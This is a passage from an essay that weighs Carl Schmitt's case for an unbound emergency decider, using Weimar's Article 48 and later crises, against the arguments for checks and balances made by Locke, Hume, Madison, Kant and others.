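Schmitt also offers something like a proof. He says that every profession has to assume something about people. Teachers assume that pupils can learn, and theologians assume that people need redemption. Someone who thinks about politics is thinking about possible enemies, so he cannot begin by assuming that people are harmless.

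This makes the claim hard to refute but rather uninformative. If a theory counts as political only when it allows for enemies, then every political theory will allow for them, whatever people are like. Schmitt needs historical evidence to show that people really are dangerous. He cites Tocqueville on the French nobles who were still praising the mildness of the common people shortly before the Terror, and he says that Russia's doomed upper classes had the same illusions about the peasants. These are good examples of rulers misjudging their subjects, but one could find at least as many cases of subjects making the same mistake about their rulers.

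### From possible enemies to someone who decides

*Political Theology* (1922, translated into English in 1985) opens with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The exception is an emergency that the law has not foreseen. Schmitt never explains in one place how his view of man supports this definition, but the two books fit together roughly as follows.

1. Any quarrel, whether about religion, wages or language, can grow until it divides people into groups that are ready to kill each other.
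2. Nobody can therefore list in advance the threats that a state will face, or the measures that will defeat them.
3. Laws work only when life is more or less normal. "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos."
4. When normal life breaks down, every side claims to be defending public order, so someone has to decide whether there is an emergency, who the enemy is and what to do.
5. By step 2, no law can bind that decision, so whoever makes it has unlimited authority.

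The first four steps are plausible. Step 4 is close to Hobbes's argument for a final judge, and Schmitt finds the same thought in Bodin, who would not let a prince's emergency measures depend on a senate's consent.

The problem is in step 5. A constitution can specify who decides in an emergency, when their power ends and who may overrule them, without foreseeing anything about the emergency itself. A hospital can likewise set which doctor is on call, when her shift ends and who may overrule her, without listing every accident it will treat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection, that legal systems contain rules about who has the authority to decide as well as rules about what to do.

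Schmitt accepts part of this. He says that a constitution can at most name the person who may act. He also says that time limits, mutual control and lists of permitted powers would make the question of sovereignty less significant without eliminating it. But a pessimist who wants to be safe from rulers as well as rebels would welcome that.

Schmitt might answer that a president in a real crisis could ignore any time limit. He could, but his soldiers might then refuse to obey him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a decider needs the support of a large part of the country to suspend anything. Many present-day democracies have law even though it seems that nobody in them could suspend the whole legal order.

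Schmitt's own version of the pessimistic premise creates a further problem. Hobbes could present his sovereign as standing outside his subjects' quarrels. Schmitt thinks a society in crisis divides into hostile groups, and the decider will normally belong to one of them or depend on it. He can then declare the other side a domestic enemy. Altshuler (2009), in *Political Realism and Political Idealism*, draws on Kant to suggest instead that the decision to make people kill and die may be safer with those who will suffer the losses, since they have more reason to avoid a war.

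### Where do liberals belong?

The two clear extremes in Schmitt's classification of theories are anarchists, who think people are good and want no government, and authoritarians, who think people are dangerous and want a strong one. In *Political Theology*, he sums up the anarchist position as the belief that the people are good and the magistrate is corruptible, and the authoritarian position as Maistre's belief that any government is good once it exists.

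Liberals come out as timid relatives of the anarchists. According to Schmitt, they treat human goodness as an argument for making the state serve society, but they never go so far as to abolish it. They have produced methods for hindering the government and no theory of what government is for. He also enjoys Donoso Cortés's description of the liberal middle class as a "discussing class". Asked to choose between Christ and Barabbas, such people would move to adjourn or appoint a commission. (He does add that this is not the last word on liberalism.)

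The two mottoes leave out anyone who thinks that the people and the magistrate are both corruptible, and who wants checks for that reason. Such a person is as pessimistic as Maistre about subjects and more pessimistic about governments, so his theory should count as genuine by Schmitt's test, but Schmitt's scheme has no place for it. Schmitt says that the separation of powers is not a "basic political principle", but this only shows how he uses the word "political", not that separated powers fail.

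### Strauss: an innocent evil

Hobbes may not fit the scheme either. Leo Strauss (1899–1973), a young German-Jewish philosopher whose fellowship application Schmitt had supported, argued this in his 1932 *Notes on Carl Schmitt*. Hobbes lets subjects put their own survival first, even in battle, so each person has a claim that comes before the state and limits what it may demand. Strauss concludes that Hobbes, despite his pessimism, founded liberalism, and that later liberals mostly forgot how dangerous people were.

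Strauss's main objection concerns the word "evil". If it does not mean guilty, it must mean evil as a hungry animal is evil. Hobbes could use the word this way because he denied that people have any natural obligations, and so denied sin. But an animal that learns from injury can also learn from teachers, so absolutists and anarchists would disagree only about how much education can do. Hobbes guessed that it could do little, liberals guess that it can do more, and anarchists think it can do almost anything. Schmitt has no better basis for his own guess, since he calls his view of man a "profession of faith". Strauss says a radical critic of liberalism would have to return to the view that human evil is moral baseness.

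Part of Strauss's argument is too quick, because a danger can be blameless and also permanent. Wolves are innocent, for example, but nobody has taught them not to eat sheep. Still, whether human enmity is permanent is a question of fact, and Strauss is right that Schmitt has not answered it.

Strauss then asks why Schmitt seems to dread a world without enemies. Schmitt writes that such a world might have interesting competitions and intrigues, but nothing for which anyone could sensibly ask people to sacrifice their lives. Strauss thinks Schmitt despises this prospect because life in such a world would be mere entertainment. That is a moral judgement, though Schmitt says he is keeping morality out of politics. Strauss adds that a man who values readiness to fight, whatever the cause, respects all serious enemies alike, much as a liberal respects all honest opinions. He calls this "a liberalism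 with the opposite polarity".

If Strauss has read Schmitt correctly, Schmitt and Hobbes have different aims. Hobbes wanted a sovereign so that people could stop being afraid. A sovereign who completely ended fear, everywhere and for good, would create the harmless life that Schmitt seems to despise.

### Meier: original sin after all

Heinrich Meier, a German philosopher, thinks that Schmitt did believe in moral evil and was hiding it. In *Carl Schmitt and Leo Strauss: The Hidden Dialogue* (1988), he compared the successive editions of Schmitt's book and argued that Schmitt had revised it partly in reply to Strauss. According to Altshuler, Meier found that the book's claims grew bolder. In 1927 politics was one domain beside morality and economics, but in the later editions any domain could become political, and politics took precedence over all of them. In Meier's reading, Schmitt's position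 really rests on faith in revelation and in original sin, and enemies exist because God and Satan are in a struggle in which nobody can be neutral.

The text gives him some support. Schmitt's strongest example of enmity is a 1656 speech in which Oliver Cromwell calls Spain an enemy by God's appointment and quotes the curse on the serpent in Genesis. Schmitt also says that in a good world priests would be as superfluous as politicians. But he warns in the same section that theology usually confuses political ideas by making them moral. In *Political Theology* he agrees that Donoso Cortés exaggerated the dogma of original sin, because the Council of Trent, which defined Catholic teaching in the sixteenth century, had said that sin injured human nature without making it worthless.

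Meier may well be right about Schmitt, whose postwar notebooks contain much theology. But Meier's reading weakens the argument for a decider, because the argument would then persuade only believers, and original sin applies to the decider as much as to anyone else.

### Article 48

Germany gave Schmitt's ideas a practical test. Under Article 48 of the 1919 Weimar constitution, the president could take "necessary measures" if public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven listed articles, which protected rights such as personal liberty, press freedom and property. He had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, at once and revoke his measures if it demanded.

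George Schwab explains in his introduction to *Political Theology* that most lawyers read the list of seven rights as a limit on the president, while Schmitt thought it restricted only which basic rights the president could suspend and left his other measures open. Schmitt drew this conclusion because different committees had drafted the sentence about necessary measures and the sentence about the seven rights. He still thought the president could set the constitution aside only for a time, to save it. Schmitt called this commissarial dictatorship, as opposed to sovereign dictatorship, which abolishes a constitution to make room for a new one.

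The first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 more than 130 times, against uprisings and economic trouble. From March 1930, President Hindenburg appointed chancellors who had no majority in parliament, according to the Museum de Fundatie's description of a photomontage by John Heartfield. Heartfield noticed that the article shared its number with the revolution of 1848, which produced the first German parliament, and captioned his picture "This is what remains of 1848!"

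The budget dispute of July 1930 showed what this meant. Weimarer Republik's online chronology, *The Weimar Republic*, gives the vote counts. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget bill by 256 to 193, and Brüning had President Hindenburg issue a modified version as an emergency decree. Two days later the Reichstag used its right to annul the decree, by 236 to 221. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, and Brüning issued the decree again. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

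Parliament's power to stop the president was quite clear on paper. It failed because the president could rule by decree and dissolve parliament, and could use the two powers together. After that, decrees largely replaced statutes.

| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 42–44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 60–66 |

Historians count the decrees slightly differently. The lower figure for 1931 and the 98 laws of 1930 come from Schneider (1953), and the lower figure for 1932 comes from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*. The museum argues that government by decree weakened the Reichstag and public confidence in the whole system, and became hard to give up, but it does not think that Article 48 destroyed the republic by itself.

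The republic had also tried another method in late 1923, when French and Belgian troops were in the Ruhr and the currency was worthless. The Reichstag passed two Enabling Acts that let the cabinet make law by decree for a short period. According to the historian Stibbe, the centrist parties had learned from the war that a temporary dictatorship on parliament's own terms was better than giving the generals full powers. The currency recovered, the powers lapsed and the republic survived. This counts against step 5, because the cabinet acted quickly in an unforeseen crisis under temporary authority. But it is not a complete answer, because another Enabling Act gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws in March 1933. The Reichstag passed that act with the Communist deputies banned or under arrest and stormtroopers in the building.

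### Who should guard the constitution?

If president and parliament disagree about what the constitution allows, someone has to decide. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), Schmitt argued that it should be the president. A judge, he wrote, applies a clear rule to a set of facts. When the rule itself is in doubt, a court that settles it is making policy, and parties will soon fight to control the court. Parliament could not do the job either, in his view, because organised interests had divided it among themselves. But the whole people elected the president for seven years, and he did not depend on any party's votes in parliament, so he could be the "neutral power" that Benjamin Constant, a French liberal, had hoped to find in a constitutional king.

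Hans Kelsen (1881–1973), an Austrian jurist who had helped create his country's constitutional court, one of the first in the world, replied the same year in *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* He argued that a guardian has to protect the constitution from those who are able to break it, and that under Article 48 the president and his ministers were the most likely to do so. Schmitt was therefore making the president a judge in his own case. Kelsen also denied that there was a sharp line between judging and making policy. Every judge has some discretion, because no rule decides every case by itself, and if a constitution leaves its judges too much, the remedy is to write it more precisely. Finally, he did not see why a president who had won a hard-fought election with the help of parties should be above them.

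Luther had argued against rebels that no one should judge his own cause, and Kelsen applied the same maxim to the ruler. Kelsen's argument is the better one. Schmitt was right that constitutional judges make political choices, but presidents do too, and a judge cannot send troops to carry out a bad one.

Neither guardian did well in 1932. Prussia held about three-fifths of Germany's people, and its caretaker government, under the Social Democrat Otto Braun, controlled a large police force. On 20 July, three days after a street battle between Nazis and Communists at Altona killed 18 people, Hindenburg used Article 48 to put the chancellor, Franz von Papen, in charge of Prussia as commissioner. Prussia went to court, and Schmitt was one of the lawyers who represented the national government, as Motuzaite records in *Die vielen Gestalten des Thomas Hobbes in der Deutung von Carl Schmitt* (2022).

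On 25 October the court found that Prussia had not neglected its duties, and that Braun's ministers kept their offices and their right to represent Prussia in the upper house. But it also held that the president could temporarily give their powers to a commissioner to restore public order, so Papen kept control of the police. In February 1933 another presidential decree took away most of what the judgment had left the ministers, and by then Hermann Göring was in charge of the Prussian police. Kelsen's defenders can say that this court was weaker than the one he wanted. Schmitt's position is harder to defend, because the president, whom he wanted as guardian of the constitution, was the attacker in this case.

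### The decider arrives

In *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932), Schmitt warned that a party hostile to the constitution might win power lawfully and then deny its rivals the same chance. He advised letting the president exclude such parties, and Schwab, a sympathetic reader, takes the warning as evidence that Schmitt was trying to save the republic. The warning was a good one, but President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. A month later, after a fire in the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended civil liberties. The decree stayed within the limit that Schmitt's opponents had carefully defended, since it named exactly the seven articles that Article 48 allowed the president to suspend. Suspending those seven was enough for a dictatorship, because the suspension had no time limit and Hindenburg would not use his power to end it.

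Schmitt joined the Nazi party in May 1933. When he reissued *Political Theology* the following year, he removed favourable references to Erich Kaufmann, a Jewish colleague and former friend. Over the summer of 1934, Hitler had scores of people shot without trial, among them leaders of his own stormtroopers and General Kurt von Schleicher, a former chancellor whose circle Schmitt had advised. On 1 August, Schmitt published "The Führer Protects the Law" in the lawyers' journal he edited. He argued that a true leader is also a judge, and that Hitler had therefore created law directly by having these people killed in a moment of danger.

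Scholars disagree about whether Schmitt's theory led him to support Hitler, and ambition explains a good deal. He had advised Hindenburg's governments before he praised Hitler's, and in 1936 an SS newspaper exposed him as an opportunist, after which he lost most of his influence. His antisemitism was also genuine, and it outlasted his career. Still, his 1934 article does not contradict his 1922 book. If whoever successfully decides on the exception has unlimited authority, Schmitt had no ground for saying that Hitler had exceeded his. In the Weimar years he had insisted that the president was acting under a constitution and had to restore it. He later abandoned this position, which was the only part of his theory that could have given him grounds to condemn the killings.

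### A crack in Leviathan

Schmitt returned to Hobbes in 1938 with *The Leviathan in the State Theory of Thomas Hobbes* to explain why Hobbes's state had perished. Motuzaite notes two of his answers, that Hobbes had conceived the state as a machine and that he had chosen the wrong symbol for it, the biblical sea monster. Schmitt's more important answer concerns belief. In chapter 37 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes lets the sovereign decide which miracles people must publicly acknowledge, but allows each subject to believe or disbelieve them in his heart, "because thought is free".

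Schmitt thought that this small reservation had destroyed the state. He argued that later writers reversed the priority, making private freedom the rule and the sovereign's authority the exception. Churches, parties and trade unions grew within the protected private sphere and eventually took control of the state from inside. He blamed Jewish thinkers in particular, beginning with Spinoza, and the book's antisemitism is part of its argument. Some readers have nevertheless taken the book as a veiled criticism of the Nazi state, partly because Schmitt stresses that subjects owe obedience only in return for protection.

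Schmitt's diagnosis that private disbelief ruins a state is historically doubtful. Frederick the Great let his Prussian subjects believe more or less what they liked, and he remained an absolute king for 46 years. Luther and Hobbes also both conceded that no prince can see into a heart, so if Schmitt is right, no sovereign has ever been secure. A ruler who took the diagnosis seriously would have to keep searching for inner enemies, because he could never know whether he had found them all.

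### Do emergencies still need an unbound decider?

Schmitt's idea remains influential despite his damaged reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many see it as the basis of recent calls for an executive free of legal limits. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, gave probably the best modern defence in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that legislatures and courts lack the information and speed to act in a crisis, so they hand over broad powers to the executive and approve the results later. They think this is unavoidable, and tolerable because a president still has to win elections and keep the public's trust.

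The first half of this defence fairly describes how governments behaved after the September 2001 attacks and during the 2008 financial crisis. The second half is incompatible with absolute sovereignty, because a president who has to face the voters on a fixed date answers to his subjects. The defence works only if he cannot cancel the election.

Bruce Ackerman, another American lawyer, replies directly to the claim that law cannot bind what it cannot foresee. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposes letting a president act alone for a week or two. The president would then need a majority of the legislature to continue for two months, 60 per cent for the next two, then 70, then 80. The scheme defines the threat only in general terms, but it makes an emergency harder to prolong as time passes.

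Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), compared the emergency powers in national constitutions with deaths from natural disasters. For disasters of similar severity, more people died where constitutions gave the executive greater advantages. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as an excuse to gain power. A supporter of unbound power would have expected fewer deaths in those countries, though the finding is a correlation and may not apply to civil wars.

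A recent case comes closer to Schmitt's subject. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law against what he called anti-state forces and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. Within about three hours, 190 members had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, and before dawn he agreed to lift it. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office by eight votes to none. It ruled that there had been no emergency of the kind the constitution requires, a question that Schmitt had said no legal standard could settle.

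In South Korea, as in Weimar Germany, a majority of parliament could end the president's emergency measures. But unlike a Weimar president, a South Korean president cannot dissolve parliament. The rule's success also depended on how people acted. The court noted that citizens had blocked the troops and that many soldiers had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Germany in 1932 is still the hardest case for Schmitt's critics. After the July election, Nazis and Communists together held 319 of the Reichstag's 608 seats, enough to bring down any government and to refuse any emergency powers. Ackerman's scheme would have given that majority a veto. A lawyer in Berlin that summer might understandably have preferred to rely on one man, President Hindenburg, but Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor six months later.

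## The same premise as an argument for checks

Schmitt sorted political thinkers into those who distrust the magistrate and those who distrust the people. Many writers have distrusted both, some of them as pessimistic about human nature as Maistre. They wanted checks, arrangements that let some holders of power stop, judge or remove others.

### Polecats and lions

John Calvin (1509–1564), who led the Reformation in Geneva, believed in original sin as firmly as Luther did. In the last chapter of his *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, he says that monarchy easily becomes despotism, aristocracy easily becomes the rule of a faction, and democracy becomes sedition most easily of all. He prefers aristocracy, or a mixture of aristocracy and democracy, because few kings control themselves well enough to stay just, and few are shrewd enough to see what is best. Human "vice or imperfection" therefore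 makes it safer for many to govern together, since they can help and advise one another, and act as "censors and masters" if one of them claims too much.

This argument rests on rulers' ignorance as well as their wickedness, so it applies to well-meaning rulers too. But Calvin did not mean it as a reason to rebel. He praises people who defend a liberty they already have, and he says that magistrates who let it shrink are traitors to their country. For people whom God has put under a king, however, he calls even the wish for a revolution "altogether criminal". Later in the chapter he makes an exception for magistrates whose office exists to restrain kings, like the ephors of Sparta. The pastors of Magdeburg gave their city council much the same duty.

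John Locke (1632–1704), an English philosopher, attacked absolute monarchy more directly in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). In section 93 he imagines people leaving the state of nature and agreeing that all but one of them will live under laws, while that one keeps his old liberty and gains power and impunity. Locke says that people who agreed to this would be taking care to avoid polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be devoured by lions.

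Hobbes had argued that a ruler whom nobody can match has little reason to strike first. Locke asks what that same advantage would allow the ruler to do. In section 137 he adds that a man at the mercy of one commander of a hundred thousand men is much worse off than a man at the mercy of a hundred thousand separate individuals. The individuals would get in each other's way, but the commander's soldiers would all act together.

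Locke's image of the polecats is a little unfair to Hobbes, whose state of nature is full of people who kill. But Locke has identified a gap in the case for a master. Showing that the ruler is no worse than his subjects is not enough, because he can do much more harm than they can.

C. S. Lewis (1898–1963), the English literary scholar and Christian writer, put the argument most briefly in his 1943 essay "Equality". He says he is a democrat because he believes in the fall of man. He thinks most democrats follow Rousseau in believing that people are so wise and good that everyone deserves a share in government, but he does not think he himself deserves a share in governing even a hen-roost. He does not dispute Aristotle's claim that some people are fit only to be slaves, but he rejects slavery because he sees nobody fit to be a master.

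Maistre said that man left to himself is too wicked to be free, and Lewis could agree. But Lewis's argument shows only that nobody deserves unchecked power. Hobbes claimed that somebody had to have it, not that the sovereign deserved it. An opponent of Hobbes therefore needs to describe a government that works without anyone having unchecked power.

### Offices for knaves

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) thought one could design such a government without first deciding how bad people are. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he accepts the maxim that anyone planning a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only for his private interest. He finds it strange that a maxim should be true in politics and false in fact, and gives two explanations. People behave worse in groups than alone, because a man who does something shabby for his party can count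 on the party's approval. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if 51 of 100 senators vote from self-interest, the senate acts as if all 100 did.

Hume assumes the worst about people when designing a government, just as an engineer designs a bridge for the heaviest lorry that might cross it, even though most lorries are lighter. His argument does not require most people to be wicked, so someone who rejects original sin can accept it.

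Hume's example is rather awkward for him. He thought the House of Commons could take over the whole British government, because it alone could grant money. He says Cicero or Tacitus would have expected it to. He explains its restraint by the well-paid offices the crown could hand out. Enough members wanted one that they and the honest members together would vote to protect the king's share of power. Hume admits that people call this corruption, and that the crown's influence varies with the talents of whoever is king or minister, so nobody can fix it at the right strength.

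James Madison (1751–1836), later president of the United States, tried to build a more regular system of checks. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), which urged New Yorkers to accept the proposed federal constitution, he starts from a premise close to Hobbes's: "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." He argues that a government of men must first be able to control the governed and must then be made to control itself. He considers elections the main way to do this, but says experience has shown that they are not enough.

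Madison therefore wants the members of each branch of government to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. Each officer needs the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive for using them. As Madison puts it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who wants to be important will defend the powers of the Senate, whether or not he cares about liberty. Because the legislature will naturally be the strongest branch, Madison divides it into two houses. He doubts that an absolute veto would be enough to protect the president, who might lack the nerve to use it in ordinary times and misuse it in extraordinary ones.

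Madison also has an answer to writers who want a ruler above everyone's quarrels. He agrees that a majority may oppress a minority, and that one remedy is a power independent of society, such as a hereditary king. But he calls this "a precarious security", because such a ruler may side with the majority or turn against both sides. The same objection applies to Maistre's disinterested sovereign and Schmitt's neutral president. Although a ruler who depends on no party has less reason to favour one, no party can stop him if he does. Madison prefers a large country with so many interests and religious sects that an unjust majority would be hard to form.

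The weak point in Madison's plan is the assumption that officers will be loyal to their offices. They may be loyal to a party instead, and one party may hold several offices. The three officers who were supposed to police one another would then be allies. Hume had seen how much people will excuse out of loyalty to a party, but Madison says little here about parties that reach across the branches of government.

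### A master who needs a master

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) combined the argument for a master with the argument against one. The sixth thesis of his *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) goes roughly as follows.

1. A man living among others abuses his freedom. His reason wants a law that limits everybody, but his selfishness tempts him to exempt himself.
2. He therefore needs a master to break his will and make him obey a law under which everyone can be free.
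3. The master can come only from the human race.
4. The master is therefore an animal who needs a master too.

Kant says it makes no difference whether the master is one person or an elected group, since each member will abuse his freedom if nobody above him can enforce the law. The highest authority would have to be "just in himself, and yet a man". He concludes that a complete solution is impossible, because nobody can build anything perfectly straight from wood as crooked as man. Even an approximate solution needs a correct idea of a constitution, long experience and the good will to accept it, and he expects these to come together very late, if ever.

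Kant uses Hobbes's regress argument but draws a different conclusion. He points out that the person at the end of the chain, whom nobody restrains, has the same nature that made restraint necessary. Hobbes's claim and Kant's are compatible, and if both are true, every state has somebody at the top whom no one may lawfully stop and who will probably misuse his position.

Kant headed one part of *Theory and Practice* (1793) "Against Hobbes", but he argues there that only the head of state may coerce others without being open to coercion, since otherwise each superior would need another above him, without end. He also denies that subjects may rebel, even against a tyrant, because neither the people nor the ruler can judge their own cause, and a third party who could judge between them would be another head above the head of state.

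Hobbes had said that a sovereign cannot wrong his subjects, a claim Kant calls "quite terrifying". Kant thinks subjects have rights that they cannot give up, although they may not use force to defend them. They may say in print that a law is unjust, and he calls this freedom of the pen "the only safeguard of the rights of the people". He argues that to assume the ruler never makes mistakes is to treat him as more than human.

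This is a weak safeguard against the master Kant described in 1784, who could silence his critics. In October 1794 the king of Prussia reprimanded Kant for his writings on religion, and Kant promised to publish nothing more on the subject.

Kant may also have been less sure about resistance than he sounds. Beck's *Kant and the Right of Revolution* cites unpublished notes in which Kant allows resistance where the constitution provides a formal procedure for finding that the monarch has broken the original contract. In the notes he believed England had such a procedure, but in his 1793 essay he says the British constitution has none.

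In *Theory and Practice*, Kant also objects to absolute rule on grounds that do not depend on anyone's wickedness. He considers a ruler who treats his subjects as a kind father treats small children, and decides for them how they ought to be happy. He calls this the greatest despotism conceivable, because the subjects have no rights and can only hope that the ruler will be good to them.

### A state for devils

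Two years later Kant was more hopeful. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he answers the complaint that only a nation of angels could run a republic. The problem of organising a state, he writes, "can be solved even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". The devils all need general laws to survive, but each secretly hopes to be exempt from them. A good constitution sets their selfish wishes against one another, so they behave in public as if they had no such wishes.

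Suppose the devils need a wall around their town. Each wants to evade the tax for it but wants the others to pay, so he will vote for inspectors, who will catch him as well as his neighbours. The town then gets its wall without any of the devils becoming better.

This does not obviously fit with Kant's view in his 1784 essay that a solution requires good will and that a complete one is impossible. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been solving an easier problem. In the earlier essay he sought a supreme authority that is itself just. The devils' constitution produces only lawful behaviour, though that would be enough for most people who fear robbers or tyrants.

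Even the easier problem may be harder than Kant thought. He says that it "must be capable of solution", but offers little evidence beyond the remark that existing states, though badly organised, already come close in their outward conduct to what justice requires. Intelligence would help the devils see the value of laws, but it would also help them conspire, and Kant does not explain what would stop the inspectors from taking bribes or working with the judges to rob everyone else.

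The argument also assumes that the devils put survival first. Earlier in the same supplement, Kant says people often go to war just to show their courage. Hobbes's vain men, who will fight over a smile, might refuse a constitution that gave them safety but no glory.

*Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* applies the same idea of balance to the whole world. Kant prefers many independent states, despite the danger of war between them, to one monarchy over them all. He argues that laws lose force as a state grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would eventually collapse into anarchy.

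### Did the absolutists forget the ruler?

Reinhold Niebuhr thought he could explain why pessimists so often end up supporting an absolute ruler. He wrote *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944) during the war against Hitler. He believed democrats had tied their cause to a flattering view of human nature, which events were refuting, and he wanted to defend democracy without it. He criticised Locke, for example, for treating self-interest mainly as self-preservation, when most of the great conflicts in history had come from ambition and pride.

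Niebuhr says that a consistent pessimism about people's capacity for justice "invariably leads to absolutistic political theories". A paragraph later he says that the absolutists' pessimism is not consistent, because they do not apply it to the ruler. He seems to use "consistent" first for the belief that people have almost no sense of justice, so that only overwhelming force can hold them together, and then for applying that belief to everyone, including the ruler. He adds that power makes people more inclined to injustice.

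Niebuhr's "invariably" is too strong, because Kant prescribes a republic even for devils with no sense of justice. Kant may be wrong that it would work, but that would be a mistake about constitutions, and Niebuhr would need to show why selfish people cannot keep one another in order.

Luther called most princes fools or scoundrels, and Hobbes, Maistre and Schmitt all admitted that people in office may abuse their power. The accusation that absolutists exempt the ruler from their pessimism is therefore not quite right, and simply forgetting the ruler's flaws cannot explain how the four differ from Madison.

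A weaker form of the accusation does fit some of them. Hobbes and Maistre partly exempted the ruler from their pessimism by arguing that his position makes him less dangerous than his character would suggest. Luther made no such exemption but still told subjects not to resist him.

Niebuhr also charged Luther and Hobbes with fearing anarchy more than tyranny. Both did, but this is not a mistake in logic, since anarchy might be worse. It also does not explain the whole disagreement, because some defenders of checks share the fear. Hume thought authority has the stronger claim when it conflicts with liberty, since society cannot exist without authority. Yet he also wrote that authority perhaps ought never to become "quite entire and uncontroulable" (*On Government*, a modern selection of his essays).

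### Four further premises

People who fear one another can have an unlimited ruler, a government with checks, or no government. A writer who argues from pessimism about human nature to absolute sovereignty has to show that an unlimited ruler is better than no government, and that a government with checks will not last or will not protect anyone.

1. **Is the ruler as dangerous as the ruled?** This concerns what he is likely to do with his power as well as how good a man he is.
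2. **Is tyranny or anarchy worse?** If an unlimited ruler does less harm than civil war, a frightened people may sensibly accept him even though he is wicked.
3. **Can rival powers hold each other in balance?** If they always end up fighting, a government with checks is only a slow way back to the state of nature.
4. **Are subjects fit to judge their ruler?** If they are not, elections and rights of resistance will remove good rulers as readily as bad ones.

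The table gives each writer's answers, with some simplification.

| Writer | Is the ruler as dangerous as the ruled? | Which is worse? | Can rival powers balance? | Are subjects fit to judge? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luther | As sinful, but a mob is worse | Anarchy | Not at first; partly from 1530 | They may refuse orders, not rebel | No revolt from below |
| Hobbes | Less | Anarchy | No | Only when their lives are in danger | Absolute sovereign |
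| Maistre | Usually less | Anarchy | Not within a state, unless they act as one sovereign | No | Absolute sovereign, perhaps under a papal veto |
| Schmitt | Does not treat him as a special danger | Anarchy | Not in an emergency | No legal standard can settle it | A decider whom law does not bind |
| Calvin | Yes | Fears both | Yes | Magistrates are, private people are not | Shared rule, where it already exists |
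| Locke | More | Tyranny | Yes | Yes | Limited government that the people may remove |
| Hume | Yes | Anarchy, by a little | Yes, if interests are well arranged | Only in extreme cases | Mixed government |
| Madison | Yes | Each leads to the other | Yes | Yes, but elections are not enough | Separated powers in a large republic |
| Kant | Yes | Anarchy | Yes, by 1795 | In print, not by force | A republic with no right to rebel |
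| Niebuhr | More | Fears both | Yes | Well enough | Democracy with checks |
| Lewis | Yes | Does not compare them | Takes it for granted | Not very, but nobody is fitter | Democracy |

The two camps differ most clearly on whether rival powers can restrain one another. Every defender of checks thinks they can, and most defenders of absolute power deny it. Maistre is the awkward case, because he accepted England's king, Lords and Commons but counted them as one sovereign. Opinions about anarchy and about voters divide the camps less well. Hume and Kant feared anarchy more than tyranny, and Lewis had a low opinion of voters but still wanted them to vote.

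The question about balance matters so much because, if checks work, nobody has to choose between tyranny and anarchy, and which is worse becomes much less important. If checks never work, that choice is the only one left, and even someone who thinks rulers are dreadful might prefer a tyrant.

Checks may work only some of the time. Suppose that a century with a civil war brings ten units of harm, a peaceful century under an absolute ruler brings one, and a peaceful century under a government with checks brings none. If absolute rule never broke down, average harm would be lower under checks if they led to civil war in fewer than 10 per cent of centuries. But absolute rulers can lose their subjects' obedience too. If 5 per cent of their centuries ended in civil war, absolute rule would bring 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 units of harm on average, and checks would be less harmful as long as their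 failure rate was below 14.5 per cent. The figures are invented, but the comparison depends on how often each kind of government fails, which a pessimist cannot learn from any doctrine about human nature.

### Changing one answer

When Luther conceded in 1530 that princes might resist the emperor, he changed his answer about rival powers and left the other three alone.

Hobbes believed that divided powers destroy each other. If he had thought instead that a king, a parliament and a court could restrain one another without fighting, his theory would not have needed an unlimited power, because each power could be limited by another. He could still have feared civil war, distrusted private judgement and held that a king's interests usually match his people's. Hobbes tells subjects to put up with a king who plunders them because he thinks the alternative is war. If a court could stop the plunder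 peacefully, he would have no reason to give this advice. His position would probably be close to Hume's, with a strong government, little patience for rebels and a king who could not tax without consent.

Locke's argument moves in the opposite direction, toward absolute sovereignty, if the people are poor judges. He says that the people shall judge when a government breaks its trust, and he expects them to put up with many mistakes and rise only after "a long train of abuses". Suppose instead that crowds judge as badly as Luther feared. Locke's legislature would still have to respect natural law and could not take property without consent, but nobody on earth could hold it to these limits, even if Locke still thought rulers were dangerous. Regular elections would not solve this, because they also rely on subjects to judge their rulers. Since Locke already treats the legislature as the supreme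 power in the state, with the executive below it, it would now be close to Bodin's sovereign, which natural law binds and only God may judge.

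## Which is the greater danger, the ruler or the lack of one?

Hobbes held that civil war is worse than almost any ruler, and that a monarch's interests are the same as his people's. He had little evidence for either claim, and Locke and Kant had little more for their objections. Economists, historians and anthropologists have since collected a good deal of evidence, although much of it is controversial.

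### The bandit who stays

The American economist Mancur Olson (1932–1998) read about a monarchist in a poor Italian village who said that a king owns his country as a man owns his house, so he fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson examines how true this is.

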